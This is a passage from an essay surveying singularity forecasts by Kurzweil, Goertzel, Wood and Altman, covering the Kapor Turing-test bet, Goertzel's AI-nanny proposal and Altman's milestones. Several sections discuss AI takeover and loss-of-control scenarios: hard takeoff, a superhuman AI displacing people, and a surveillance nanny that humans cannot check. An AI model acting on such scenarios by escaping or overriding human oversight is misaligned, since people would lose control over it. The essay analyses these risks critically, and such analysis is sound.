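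AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs how the book dates the singularity. In the early 2030s, Kurzweil expects $1,000 to buy 10^17 calculations per second and the world to spend a trillion dollars a year on computing. That is a billion times $1,000, so each year's new computers would perform 10^26 calculations per second, the same as ten billion human brains. He doesn't think this will change human life enough to count as the singularity. He dates the singularity to the mid-2040s, when he expects $1,000 to buy 10^26 calculations per second, which would make a year's new computers a billion times more powerful than all human brains together.

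AI Impacts objects that Kurzweil gives no reason for setting the threshold at a billion. Manufacturing the equivalent of every human brain each year would probably be disruptive enough. The 2045 date therefore depends on Kurzweil's judgement about how much change is enough, which can't be derived from price trends.

The threshold date depends even more on growth continuing to speed up. Going from 10^17 to 10^26 takes about thirty doublings, and fitting them into roughly fourteen years requires one every five or six months. In 2024, Kurzweil reported a doubling about every sixteen months. At that rate, thirty doublings would take forty years, and growth would not reach the threshold until the 2070s.

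His newer figures also fall short of his formula, which gives about 220,000-fold growth in computing per dollar between 2005 and 2023. His 2024 book reports about 11,200-fold growth, after inflation. The comparison is rough because he may not have measured the two in the same way, but a twentyfold gap suggests that computing kept getting cheaper exponentially without the extra acceleration he expected. Kurzweil nevertheless writes that "we have kept on schedule for the Singularity". The shortfall matters less for his prediction of human-level AI, because a company can spend far more than $1,000 on its computers.

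### The milestones

Kurzweil has been unusually consistent about his main dates. In a 2024 interview with the Guardian, he still stood by 2029 and 2045, according to PC Gamer.

| Milestone | Date | Where he states it |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 buys the computing capacity of a human brain | About 2023 | Essay of 2001; appendix to the 2005 book |
| AI reaches human level and passes a Turing test | 2029 | *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999); the books of 2005 and 2024 |
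| Gains in life expectancy outrun ageing | Early 2030s | Guardian interview, 2024 |
| People connect the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, to computers in the cloud | 2030s | The 2024 book |
| Singularity | 2045 | The books of 2005 and 2024 |

The longevity milestone is often called "longevity escape velocity". Someone reaches it when medicine adds more than a year to their remaining life expectancy for every year that passes. In 2005, Kurzweil expected biotechnology to provide part of this gain and "nanobots", robots a few thousandths of a millimetre across, to provide the rest by repairing the body from inside. He expected billions more nanobots in the brain's capillaries to link neurons to computers.

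### What merging is supposed to achieve

Kurzweil sees the singularity as one stage in a history of six epochs, each of which uses the information processing of the previous one to create something new. The first four are physics and chemistry, life, brains, and human technology. The fifth is the merger of technology with human intelligence. In the sixth, intelligence spreads from Earth and reorganises ordinary matter to compute as efficiently as physics allows, until the universe "wakes up".

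Kurzweil promises individuals a longer life, a much larger mind and a choice of bodies in virtual reality. He expects the artificial part of the brain to do most of the thinking eventually, because its capacity keeps doubling while the biological part's capacity is fixed. He imagines scientists who are a million times more intelligent and think a million times faster, and says they would make a century of progress in an hour. The speed alone would account for that, because a million hours is about 114 years.

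He also uses the merger to answer the fear that machines will leave people behind. He argues that we are not competing with AI if it extends our own minds. The machines will come out of our civilisation, so he thinks they "will be human, even if they are not biological". He expects people who decline to merge to live comfortably too, looked after by superhuman minds that will appear to be their devoted servants but will give only a trivial part of their attention to the task.

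Kurzweil wants people to take part in what comes next, but not everyone who shares his outlook needs the reassurance that they will. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *The Singularity Is Far* that he would "salute our new overlords" if machines with originality, humour and wit made humans obsolete.

Kurzweil's timetable weakens this reassurance. He expects AI to reach human level in 2029 and superhuman AI to help engineers build the brain links during the 2030s. So for several years people would live alongside a superhuman AI they had not merged with, and would depend on it for the technology meant to keep them safe from it. They would need to solve Yudkowsky's problem of making such an AI friendly before Kurzweil's solution was available. Kurzweil does accept that the technology could threaten our survival. He told BBC Science Focus that the singularity is the point "where we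 no longer have control of AI", which is hard to reconcile with the idea of AI as an extension of ourselves.

In Kurzweil's 2005 book, a character called Molly asks how she will know the singularity has arrived. Kurzweil jokes that she will have a million e-mails in her inbox. He gives a date and a measure of computing power, but she could not use either to judge whether life had improved.

### The bet with Mitchell Kapor

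The Turing test, proposed by the mathematician Alan Turing in 1950, asks whether a computer can pass for a person in written conversation. In 2002 Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, bet Kurzweil that no computer would pass it by 2029. The $20,000 stakes go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, if Kapor wins, and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002, *Bet 1*).

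Turing left most of the details open, so the two men wrote their own rules, which are demanding. As Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, set them out, three judges interview one computer and three human "foils" by text message. Each judge talks to each candidate for two hours, which makes 24 hours of interviews in all. The candidates may invent their life histories. The computer has to do two things:

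- It must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human.
- When the judges rank the candidates from least to most human, its median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three foils.

The second condition is strict because somebody has to come last in each ranking, so even a computer that the judges could not tell from a person could fail through bad luck. The rules allow further attempts until the end of 2029. They also bar anyone with a neural implant that adds machine intelligence from serving as a judge or foil, so the merged people Kurzweil hopes for could not take part.

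Kurzweil has not tried to claim success by a low standard. In 2014, the organisers of a contest announced that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed the Turing test. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), Kurzweil found the program lacking, posted a transcript and predicted a long period of dubious claims.

The best-known recent experiment is harder to dismiss. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, reported it in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* in 2025. Each interrogator held two text conversations at once for five minutes, one with a person and one with a program, and then chose which was the person. The participants were undergraduates and paid online volunteers.

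When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to act as a shy young person who knew internet slang, interrogators picked it as the human 73% of the time. They picked Meta's Llama 3.1, with the same instructions, 56% of the time. Guessing would have produced 50%. Without the persona, the figures fell to 36% for GPT-4.5 and 38% for Llama 3.1. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, scored 23%, slightly above the 21% for OpenAI's GPT-4o without a persona. ELIZA is not more intelligent than GPT-4o, so the test was clearly measuring conversational style as well as intelligence.

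This was a real pass of a short test, but it does not settle the bet. Kapor's judges would have two hours with each candidate, at least 24 times as long, to look for contradictions, lapses of memory and odd gaps in knowledge. As of October 2026, the bet appears to be unsettled. Many people thought the prediction absurd in 1999, but in September 2025 forecasters on Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) gave an 85% chance that an AI would pass the bet's version of the test in time.

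### Longer lives and brain links

The other milestones are further from being met. No treatment has been shown to slow human ageing by nearly as much as escape velocity requires. Over the long run, life expectancy at birth in the longest-lived countries rose by about three months a year, but many of those gains came from preventing deaths in childhood, which does little for an adult who hopes to live until 2045. Kurzweil's date is still several years away, but meeting it would require a sudden break from this trend, whereas his other arguments usually rely on trends continuing.

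Kurzweil predicts that brain links will add new layers of thought to the neocortex, but nobody has shown how to do that. Existing links help people act on intentions they already have. Surgeons have implanted them in a small number of people, mostly with paralysis, who use them to move a cursor or turn attempted speech into words. Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company, put its first device into a person in January 2024. The device has 1,024 electrodes, while the human cortex has about 16 billion neurons, or roughly 16 million per electrode.

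Kurzweil says 86% of his 147 predictions were correct, according to Futurism, but IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* argues that many of them look less impressive on close inspection. Some clearly failed, such as his prediction that by 2009 computers would "disappear" and displays would be written directly onto our retinas. Merging with machines requires progress in both computing and the human body, and his forecasts about computing have generally been more accurate than his forecasts about bodies.

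### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves disputed the 2045 date in *MIT Technology Review* in 2011. They argued that faster hardware is useless without the software of intelligence. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* describes their argument that people could get that software by understanding the brain in detail, duplicating brains, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen thought that science would have to accelerate massively for people to understand the brain by 2045.

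He and Greaves expected the opposite, because of what they called the "complexity brake". In a passage that The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quoted, they wrote that the brain is getting harder to understand as we learn more about it, because each discovery reveals further variation to explain. Their example, which Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* also took up, was that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy doesn't tell you how the parts work together to keep it in the air.

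In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen did not seem to have read his 2005 book, which already dealt with such objections. In the book, he had argued that the resolution of brain scanners was doubling every year and that working models soon followed the data. He also held that the brain's design must be simpler than the brain itself, because the genome has to specify it. The genome has about three billion letters at two bits each, or some 750 million bytes, and much of it is repetitive. This is a fair point about the starting design, but an adult brain is also the product of decades of growth and learning, and even a short design can be very hard to infer from the brain it produces.

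As it turned out, AI advanced without either side winning the argument about neuroscience. Kurzweil had expected engineers to get the software by reverse-engineering the brain. Instead, they trained large neural networks, only loosely inspired by the brain, on huge amounts of text. This was closest to building something from scratch, the last of Allen's routes. So the complexity brake did not stop AI, but it may still stop the merger. Someone who wants to extend a living neocortex has to know what its signals mean and how to add to them without doing damage, and a clever language model does not remove that need. (It might help with the research, of course.)

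### Exponentials and S-curves

Nothing physical grows exponentially forever. Rabbits in a new habitat multiply until they run short of food, and a graph of their numbers then levels off, forming an S-curve. Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster, argues that the growth of complexity and technology follows S-curves too. His criticism is awkward for Kurzweil because Kurzweil used Modis's list of 28 milestones, from the Milky Way to the internet, as evidence that evolution keeps accelerating.

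An S-curve and an exponential are almost impossible to tell apart at first. When a standard S-curve has reached 10% of its ceiling, the matching exponential is only 11% higher, and at the halfway point it is twice as high. A factor of two is hardly visible on graphs like Kurzweil's, which cover many powers of ten, so a straight line on such a graph cannot show that the ceiling is far away.

The graph of historical milestones has another weakness. It plots how long ago each event happened against the time until the next one. Since the next event has also already happened, the gap can't be longer than the time since the earlier event, so only old events can have long gaps. People also remember recent inventions better and list more of them. Both effects would make progress appear to accelerate towards the present, no matter when someone drew the graph.

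Kurzweil agrees that each technological method follows an S-curve, but replies that a new method takes over when the old one runs out. Computing had already gone through electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, and in 2001 he expected three-dimensional circuits to come next. This history is good evidence that the trend can continue after one method ends, but weaker evidence that there will always be another method or that it will arrive on time.

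The computer scientist Nick Szabo objected more generally that computation cannot grow exponentially forever. It needs particles, and even a civilisation that expands in every direction at the speed of light gains access to them only in proportion to the cube of time, which in the long run is slower than any exponential. Kurzweil accepts that there are physical limits but thinks we will not come near them this century. He may well be right, in which case we could infer little about 2045 from those limits.

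Szabo also pointed out that the exponential growth has been in particular operations, such as arithmetic, and not in general intelligence. People once saw mental arithmetic as a mark of intelligence, and machines now do it on a vast scale without anyone calling it a singularity. He expected specialised programs to beat any general one in the market. The success of general-purpose language models counts against that prediction, but his first point still applies to Kurzweil, who calculated the date of 2045 by treating a billion times more computing as nearly the same as a billion times more intelligence, which is not obviously right.

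### Would it still be you?

Even if everything happens on schedule, the merged people of 2045 may not be the same people who hoped for the merger. Kurzweil takes this possibility seriously. In his essay "Who am I — What am I" (reprinted in Kurzweil, *celebrating*), he first asks whether he is simply the collection of molecules in his body. He thinks not, because the body constantly replaces its molecules while a pattern persists, much as a stream keeps its shape while the water changes.

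Kurzweil himself describes a well-known difficulty with this view. If someone scanned his brain while he slept and built a perfect copy, he would not agree to die the next morning just because the copy would live on. So a copy with the same pattern is not enough for him to survive. But if surgeons replaced his brain a little at a time with artificial parts, he would seem to survive each step, and the final result could be identical to the copy. He trusts gradual replacement because it already happens to us in ordinary life.

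Even if Kurzweil is right about replacement, merging would mostly expand the mind. He expects its artificial part to have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part in the 2030s, and millions of times by 2045. The original person could survive intact as less than a millionth of the whole and have little influence on what the whole wants. Vinge had the same worry about immortal minds that grow.

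A merged person might be glad of the change, but that would be poor evidence for someone deciding today, because a mind with new desires would probably approve of having them. People are also less free to decline than it seems if, as Kurzweil told Fortune, "strictly biological" humans will be unable to understand the world that merged humans are building.

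## Goertzel and Wood: two programmes for a "positive singularity"

Ben Goertzel and David Wood both think people can work towards a positive singularity now. Goertzel, an AI researcher who popularised the term "artificial general intelligence", wants to build such an AI in public and teach it to be good. Wood wants people to agree on rules and monitoring before anyone builds it.

### Ten years, if we really try

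In 2006, Goertzel gave a talk called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity (If We Really, Really Try)". He presented the ten years as a target, like one an athlete sets, to motivate more effort than a cautious forecast would.

The ten years ended in 2016 without a singularity. Goertzel's main project was OpenCog, an open-source attempt to build AGI by combining several methods, such as probabilistic reasoning and automatic program learning, with an explicit system of goals. By 2012, he thought the team had implemented perhaps half the design, and he was spending much of his time on narrower AI work to pay his mortgage. At the end of 2014, he reused most of the talk's title for a book of essays, and the ten years after that have also passed without a singularity.

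Goertzel can fairly say that hardly anyone was trying in 2006, since AGI research had little money. But this defence makes the target very hard to test, because anyone can blame a missed date on too little effort.

### Joy, growth and choice

Goertzel (2004), in *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, built up his idea of a good outcome one value at a time, starting with happiness. If happiness were all that mattered, the best universe might be a single endless wave of bliss in which no minds or lives as we know them survived. So he added growth, meaning an increase in the amount and complexity of patterns in the universe. But an AI that valued only happiness and growth would have a reason to replace human beings, who are not especially happy. He therefore added choice, the freedom of conscious beings to decide their own future, even if they choose to be unhappy or to stay as they are.

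Happiness, growth and choice can conflict, and so can the choices of different beings. When two beings want incompatible things, Goertzel would side with the one whose choice leads to more happiness and growth overall. This rule removes much of the protection that valuing choice was meant to give. If a superhuman AI wanted the land people lived on, and could fill it with happier and more complex minds, the rule would favour the AI. Goertzel accepted that choice could not be absolute and that the three values would need weighting, so humanity's survival might depend on the weights.

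His own hopes are kinder than the formula. He wants to become a "transhuman superbeing" and wants everyone else to have the chance, but he would not force anyone. He would also like the old human race to continue for those who prefer it.

### The "Scary Idea"

Goertzel once held the title of director of research at the Singularity Institute, which helped fund OpenCog in 2008. In 2010 he explained where he disagreed with the Singularity Institute in an essay on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). He used the name "Scary Idea" for the Singularity Institute's view that anyone who builds advanced AGI without something close to a proof of its safety will very probably end the human race. Some of the Singularity Institute's supporters had told him they hoped OpenCog would fail so that it wouldn't kill everybody.

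He had not found a clear argument for the idea anywhere, so he reconstructed one from four premises and answered each:

- **A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not care about people.** He found this reasonably plausible, although he thought that greater intelligence might bring a sense of connection with other beings.
- **Human values are fragile, so an AI with roughly human values would soon lose all respect for them.** He thought they were robust, since they have changed throughout history and already take many forms.
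- **Once an AI is intelligent enough, it will probably improve itself too fast for anyone to stop it.** He thought this "hard takeoff" was possible, but very unlikely before an AI had obviously matched a highly intelligent human, and he expected fairly gradual progress up to that point.
- **If the AI was not provably friendly, such a takeoff would probably produce a mind that did not respect people's right to exist.** He had no idea how likely this was and expected experiments with early AGIs to tell us more.

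The institute's executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, replied in 2012 in a written debate, *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*. He conceded that the institute should have published a formal argument years earlier, and offered his paper with Salamon, *Intelligence Explosion*, as the latest statement of its basic ideas. Goertzel agreed with most of the paper but answered that it showed only that a disaster was possible, which most Singularitarians already believed, and didn't argue for the Scary Idea.

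They also argued about a machine whose goal is to reshape every molecule into an image of Mickey Mouse. Muehlhauser thought such a machine would be unlikely to change its goal, however intelligent it became. Goertzel called the goal "stupid" and suspected that a real mind could never run on explicit goals alone and would drift away from this one as it interacted with the world. He admitted that he had no rigorous argument for this, and said the institute had none for its side either.

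Goertzel was right that showing a disaster to be possible doesn't show it to be likely, but this gap in the institute's argument was not a reason to build AGI. If the chance of extinction were one in ten, building AGI could still be reckless even though the Scary Idea would be false. Goertzel's reason for building it was that AGI could cure diseases and protect people from other technologies, so anyone who held it back over speculative fears was "killing my grandma". Like Yudkowsky's argument from daily deaths, this works only if waiting would do little to lower the risk.

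### Teaching instead of proof

Goertzel doubted that anyone could prove an AGI safe. A proof would need a precise mathematical definition of friendliness, which nobody has, and would rest on a theory of physics that scientists might later revise. He also suspected that any highly intelligent system with realistic computing power would be partly unpredictable.

Goertzel proposed that people build simple AGIs first, such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, and study how they behave. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) described how people might teach one. Human players would teach an OpenCog character in a video game. The character would begin with a wish for its teacher's approval, learn by watching how the teacher treated others, and learn to share before anyone explained justice to it. But Goertzel and Pitt did not want it to copy human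 motives entirely, because people often abuse unchecked power. They wanted a small set of stable top-level goals to guide much of its behaviour.

They preferred to do all this in the open, because many outside programmers can find faults that a small team would miss. Secrecy would not reliably keep an AGI out of the wrong hands, because someone could subvert a secret group's leaders, outsiders could use force against the group, or a member could defect. They also distrusted any elite that claimed to know what was best for everyone, "even if they are genuine saints".

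The obvious objection is that terrorists could use the open code to build something terrible. Goertzel and Pitt replied that much dangerous knowledge is already public and that terrorists rarely use it, apparently because few of them have the engineering skill. But a capable AI could supply the skill they lack. Goertzel had argued a year earlier that advancing technology lets people do more damage with less intelligence and fewer resources. He and Pitt wrote that neither approach was a panacea.

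They also thought governments were unlikely to ban AGI. They used the term "AGI Sputnik moment" for a breakthrough that made human-level AI look close. Before such a moment, officials could not tell dangerous research from useful work on search engines or call centres. Afterwards, AGI would look too valuable to give up, and countries could hide their research more easily than a nuclear test. Many people would count the release of ChatGPT in 2022 as such a moment, and no major government has banned AGI research since.

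### A summary of what people want

Goertzel also objected to Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). *Coherent Aggregated Volition* (2010) takes an example in which an AI should disregard Fred's plan to kill Steve, and changes the murder to a marriage. Fred wants to marry Susie, but he disapproves of marrying for sex appeal and hopes to outgrow lust. An AI could use the same reasoning to conclude that Fred doesn't "really" want to marry her. Goertzel thought most people would be wary of a machine that overruled them like this. He also thought that working out such things for yourself is part of being human, and that an AI that did it for you would take that away.

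His alternative, coherent aggregated volition (CAV), starts from the goals and beliefs people have now. He treats goals and beliefs together because a goal often makes sense only given certain beliefs. The AI would look for one set that does well on four measures:

- It is logically consistent.
- It is compact, so a short description can capture it.
- It is similar, on average, to the sets that people actually hold.
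- Its beliefs have evidence behind them.

A wish to kill Martians, for instance, would drop out because few people share it and it doesn't fit humanity's other values, whereas CEV would drop it because the person who has it hopes to become less violent.

Goertzel supported this approach with a finding from his own reasoning software. When he gave it inconsistent beliefs and had it repair them one at a time, it sometimes ended up with beliefs very far from the originals, even though a consistent set existed close to them. Searching directly for that closer set might therefore be safer than imagining people's views growing step by step, although he acknowledged that repairing beliefs is not quite the same as CEV.

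CAV stays closer than CEV to people as they are, but Goertzel expected it to inherit more of their faults. A version run in 1800 might have approved of slavery. He answered that CAV would change as people did, which helps only if the AI does nothing irreversible first. The method also leaves open how to average people's views and how much each measure counts, so rival groups could run it and get different answers. Goertzel regarded this freedom as an advantage and suspected that a precise definition of CEV would allow it too. In 2012 he and Pitt renamed the idea "coherent blended volition", because people had taken the old name to mean a simple average. A blend would have to keep enough of each group's essential views for that group to accept it.

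### A nanny for two hundred years

In 2004, Goertzel compared two futures. He tentatively preferred the first, in which an "AI Buddha" would improve itself without limit. In the second, an "AI Big Brother" would keep people safe and stop them from inventing anything too dangerous. By 2011, he had reluctantly moved towards a temporary version of the second.

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), Goertzel imagined an AI with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a huge number of robots. It would help to abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity, and block technologies that threatened its work. Its designers would give it strong inhibitions against changing its goals, rapidly increasing its intelligence, or doing anything that a large majority would oppose if they knew about it beforehand. It would have to hand control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a number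 he chose for convenience. In the meantime, people could work out what kind of singularity they wanted. In a later paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, he also considered a nanny that would prevent the singularity for ever.

Goertzel reasoned that nobody can stop technology from advancing, that it keeps making destruction easier, and that people are losing the ability to monitor it. He also thought a permanent halt would be undesirable. His argument depends most on the premise that an AI nanny is much easier to build than an AI that could safely bring about a full singularity.

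Muehlhauser and Salamon rejected that premise. According to *Nanny AI*, they suggested that a safe nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of Friendly AI. Goertzel thought the hardest of these was keeping an AI's goals intact while it repeatedly rewrites itself, and that a nanny would avoid it. But Yudkowsky thought the hardest problem was specifying any goal that wouldn't end in disaster, and a nanny with a robot army needs such a goal too.

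Goertzel told people who feared that an AI nanny would become a tyrant that an AI designed to pursue certain goals has no reason to change them. This fits poorly with his claim to Muehlhauser a few months later that real minds would drift away from stupid goals. He could say that minds drift away only from stupid goals, but he would then need a way to tell in advance which goals are stupid.

People might also struggle to supervise the nanny. Goertzel described it as only somewhat more intelligent than us, perhaps by as much as we are more intelligent than apes. He meant this to reassure people that it could spot any dangerous invention, but the same gap may leave us as unable to check its work as apes are to check their keepers' work. The nanny would at least be open to suggestions that it had misunderstood its goals, though he admitted that it might misunderstand that instruction too. The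 200-year deadline is also a risk, because the nanny would have to give up control then even if nobody had worked out how to make its successor safe.

The plan would also need either close cooperation between the most powerful governments or a single group to install the nanny without asking anyone. The proposal is strange coming from Goertzel, who distrusts elites, even though he called it "relatively offensive" and compared it to government, which he dislikes but considers necessary.

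### Goertzel's dates now

Goertzel now gives dates for human-level AI rather than for a positive singularity. Live Science's *AI singularity may come in 2027 with artificial 'super intelligence'* reported that in 2024 he expected it in three to eight years, possibly by 2027, with superintelligence perhaps soon after. He has since said "three to five years", according to TechRadar's *‘Well the end of aging and death wouldn’t be bad’*, and one to three years on the podcast AI-Curious, where he also argued that large language models alone fall short of AGI. In Electronic Specifier's *Nine predictions for AI in 2026, from the father of AGI*, he wrote that "we're not there yet" and expected no single dramatic breakthrough that year.

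Goertzel still wants AGI to be decentralised, and he argued for building it faster in Shapira's *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*. He founded SingularityNET, a platform for running AI without one central owner, and heads the Artificial Superintelligence (ASI) Alliance, a coalition of decentralised AI projects. But so far the most capable systems have come from a few large companies that keep them closed. In 2012 he and Pitt urged people to build AGI early, before computing infrastructure grew large enough for developers with little interest in ethics to rush ahead by brute force. That infrastructure now exists, so the best time for this strategy may have passed.

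### Wood's stance

Wood defines the singularity by four features in *The Singularity Principles* (2022), in a chapter on definitions that Transpolitica hosts. It is an unprecedented break in human history, triggered by AIs that are comprehensively more intelligent than people. Once it starts, it takes a decade at most, and its outcome is practically impossible to foresee.

Wood borrows the physicist James Clerk Maxwell's 1873 idea of "singular points", where a tiny influence has enormous effects, as when frost loosens a rock balanced on a mountainside. Wood concludes that people must act before the singularity begins, while they can still influence it. But Maxwell's point was that nobody can predict which way the rock will fall, so Wood also needs a reason to think that a particular action will help.

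Wood calls himself a "singularitarian" on his business card. He uses the word for a set of views, not for activism as Yudkowsky did. Transpolitica's *The Singularitarian Stance* sets out Wood's six claims:

1. AGI is possible.
2. It could arrive within a few decades.
3. It would fundamentally change human life.
4. People would find it very hard to control.
5. Some possible outcomes would be terrible.
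6. Others would be wonderful.

Someone could accept all six and still want nobody to build AGI.

Wood supports the second claim with the example of the physicist Lord Kelvin, who said in 1902 that no aeroplane would ever be practically successful. Two pilots flew the Atlantic non-stop 17 years later. The example shows that experts can badly underestimate progress, but they have also overestimated it. Wood's case for the fifth claim is stronger. Some people expect, as Yudkowsky once did, that a superintelligent AI would also be supremely ethical. Wood replies that clever people are often unethical, that an AI's idea of ethics might leave no room for us, and that a real AI might be a flawed version of the ideal one. Its designers might even prevent it from refusing harmful orders, perhaps as a defence against hackers.

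### Wood's principles, and the case for oversight

Wood's principles are mostly rules for developers of powerful technology. Before they start, they should question whether the goal is desirable, seek independent reviews and plan for rare but extreme outcomes. They should reject systems that nobody can understand, and build ones that others can verify and audit. People should stay in charge during development and be accountable for it. If developers break the principles, the work should halt, and governments should eventually write the principles into law.

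Wood also wants developers to set "tripwires". He compares assembling AI systems to piling up nuclear material, which becomes far more dangerous at a critical mass. He wants developers to assess every change for explosive consequences before they make it, and to watch constantly for signs that AGI is close, though he admits that experts disagree about which signs matter. He would also like to build a "prime directive" of kindness to humans deep into an AGI, but says people give very different answers when asked what such kindness requires.

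These rules are sensible, and most would be useful even if AGI never came, but they would be hard to enforce. Someone has to decide that a tripwire has been crossed and then make everyone stop, including competitors in other countries. Goertzel and Pitt's argument against bans also applies here, because a regulator who can't tell ordinary AI from the beginnings of AGI won't know when to order a stop.

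Goertzel's open approach doesn't require a trustworthy regulator, but it depends on the people who take the code not doing too much harm with it. In some ways the two approaches support each other, since outsiders can audit open code more easily than secret code. But they conflict over how to stop a dangerous system. A government can order one company to shut it down, but nobody can recall every copy once thousands of people have one. Wood's approach therefore depends on finding the danger before release, while Goertzel expects to learn about some of the dangers by releasing the system.

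## The heads of AI companies: a gradual singularity with dated milestones

Unlike Goertzel and Wood, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei run two of the few large companies that own the most capable AI systems. Altman heads OpenAI, and Amodei heads its rival Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Both have written accounts of a good outcome. They think AI could transform human life within about a decade, at a pace people can live with, and both have given dates for parts of the change.

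### Altman's smooth curve

*The Gentle Singularity*, which Altman published on his blog in June 2025, begins, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Vinge's school used the event horizon, the boundary of a black hole, as a metaphor for the limits of prediction. Altman seems to mean only that there is no way back, because he goes on to predict much of what will happen next.

He expects much of life in the 2030s to stay familiar. People will still love their families, play games and swim in lakes. But he expects intelligence and energy to become "wildly abundant". He thinks shortages of both have long held humanity back, and that once they are abundant, people with good governance could in theory have anything else. He expects whole classes of jobs to disappear, but hopes the world will get rich quickly enough to consider policies it could never afford before. He also hopes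 people will find new work, which may look as unreal to us as an office job would to a medieval farmer. He expects some people to "plug in" to their machines, so Kurzweil's merger remains possible, but he thinks many will choose not to.

Altman describes several feedback loops that could speed up AI progress. AI already helps researchers build better AI, which he calls a "larval version of recursive self-improvement". The money AI earns pays for more data centres, and robots may one day build other robots. He still thinks living through the singularity will feel "impressive but manageable", because people quickly get used to each advance. He writes that an exponential curve always looks vertical when you look ahead and flat when you look back.

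A few months earlier, in a post called *Three Observations*, Altman had written that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. With base-10 logarithms, each one-unit gain in intelligence takes ten times the resources, so steady progress needs exponentially growing resources. Better methods and cheaper chips can supply some of that growth, but Altman also saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop, so his gentle singularity is partly a forecast about what investors will do.

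### A two-step plan

Altman suggests that the best path might have two steps. The first is to solve the alignment problem, which he describes as robustly guaranteeing that AI systems act towards what we "collectively really want over the long-term". He cites social media feeds as a failure of alignment, because their algorithms model people's short-term preferences very well and use them to keep people scrolling against their long-term ones. The second step is to make superintelligence cheap, widely available and not too concentrated in the hands of any person, company or country. Users would have a lot of freedom within broad bounds that society sets.

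The first step of Altman's plan, solving alignment, contains nearly everything that Yudkowsky worried about. "What we collectively really want" is close to the volition Yudkowsky tried to define in 2004, and he later judged that definition unworkable for a first attempt. Altman gives years for agents, new insights and robots, but none for alignment. In the plan, he doesn't say whether anyone should wait if the milestones arrive on time but alignment is still unsolved.

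Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, made this kind of complaint soon after the essay appeared. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, he thanked Altman for setting out his views, then accused him of trying to convince people that everything will be fine when "the default is for everything to be not fine". Altman does mention serious challenges and warns that a small misalignment can do great harm when hundreds of millions of people use the same system. But "gentle" describes what happens if the challenges are overcome, and he offers little reason to expect that they will be.

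He also has a stake in the answer. The pro-technology newsletter Faster, Please! called him "hardly a disinterested observer" in *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*. OpenAI needs customers who find AI reassuring and investors who think superintelligence is close, and the essay appeals to both groups. These interests don't make the essay wrong, but they are a good reason to check its milestones against evidence from outside the company.

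### Agents and robots

Altman writes that 2025 "has seen the arrival of agents that can do real cognitive work", that 2026 will likely bring systems that can work out novel insights, and that 2027 may bring robots that can do tasks in the real world.

Altman's claim about agents, AI systems that carry out a task over many steps without a person directing each one, was more a report than a forecast, since he wrote that agents capable of "real cognitive work" had already arrived. The claim has held up. According to Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, spent almost a year on the equations of fluid flow with extensive help from Claude and OpenAI's Codex. But "real cognitive work" is a low bar. In *Three Observations* Altman had imagined something more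 definite, an agent that could do most of what a software engineer with a few years' experience can do, on tasks of up to a couple of days, with plenty of supervision. That version could be tested because it specifies how hard the work is and how much help the agent gets.

Altman's milestone for robots is set for 2027, and its wording is even looser. Factory robots have welded car bodies for decades, which is already a task in the real world, so he presumably means robots that can cope with unfamiliar places and jobs. Elsewhere in the essay he imagines something much easier to recognize, in which people build the first million humanoid robots in the usual way and those robots then dig the minerals, drive the trucks and run the factories that make more robots. Nobody was close to that in December 2026.

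### The Navier–Stokes proof

The best evidence for the 2026 milestone comes from mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and weather forecasters and aircraft designers rely on them. In 1934 Jean Leray showed that a smooth flow stays smooth for at least a short time. Nobody knew whether it must stay smooth forever or could "blow up", meaning the equations would predict infinite speed at some point in the fluid. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity, in the original sense of the word. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for an answer, as one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems.

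On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced, in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, that an internal system had proved that blow-up can happen. The company had started work on the problem a week earlier, after hearing rumours that other people had solved two of the prize problems. Some 10,000 agents found the proof in about 88 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating it into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) estimated the computing cost of the proof at $6 million to $10 million, at the prices OpenAI charges for its best public model.

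Outsiders have checked the logic fairly well. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University, told NPR that the Lean code compiled as expected and that mathematicians seemed to agree the proof was correct. A successful check shows that the conclusion follows from the formal statement of the problem, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement states the problem correctly. The Clay Institute's prize will take longer. Infobae's *Instituto Clay valorará si la solución al problema de Navier-Stokes* (2026) reported that the rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians.

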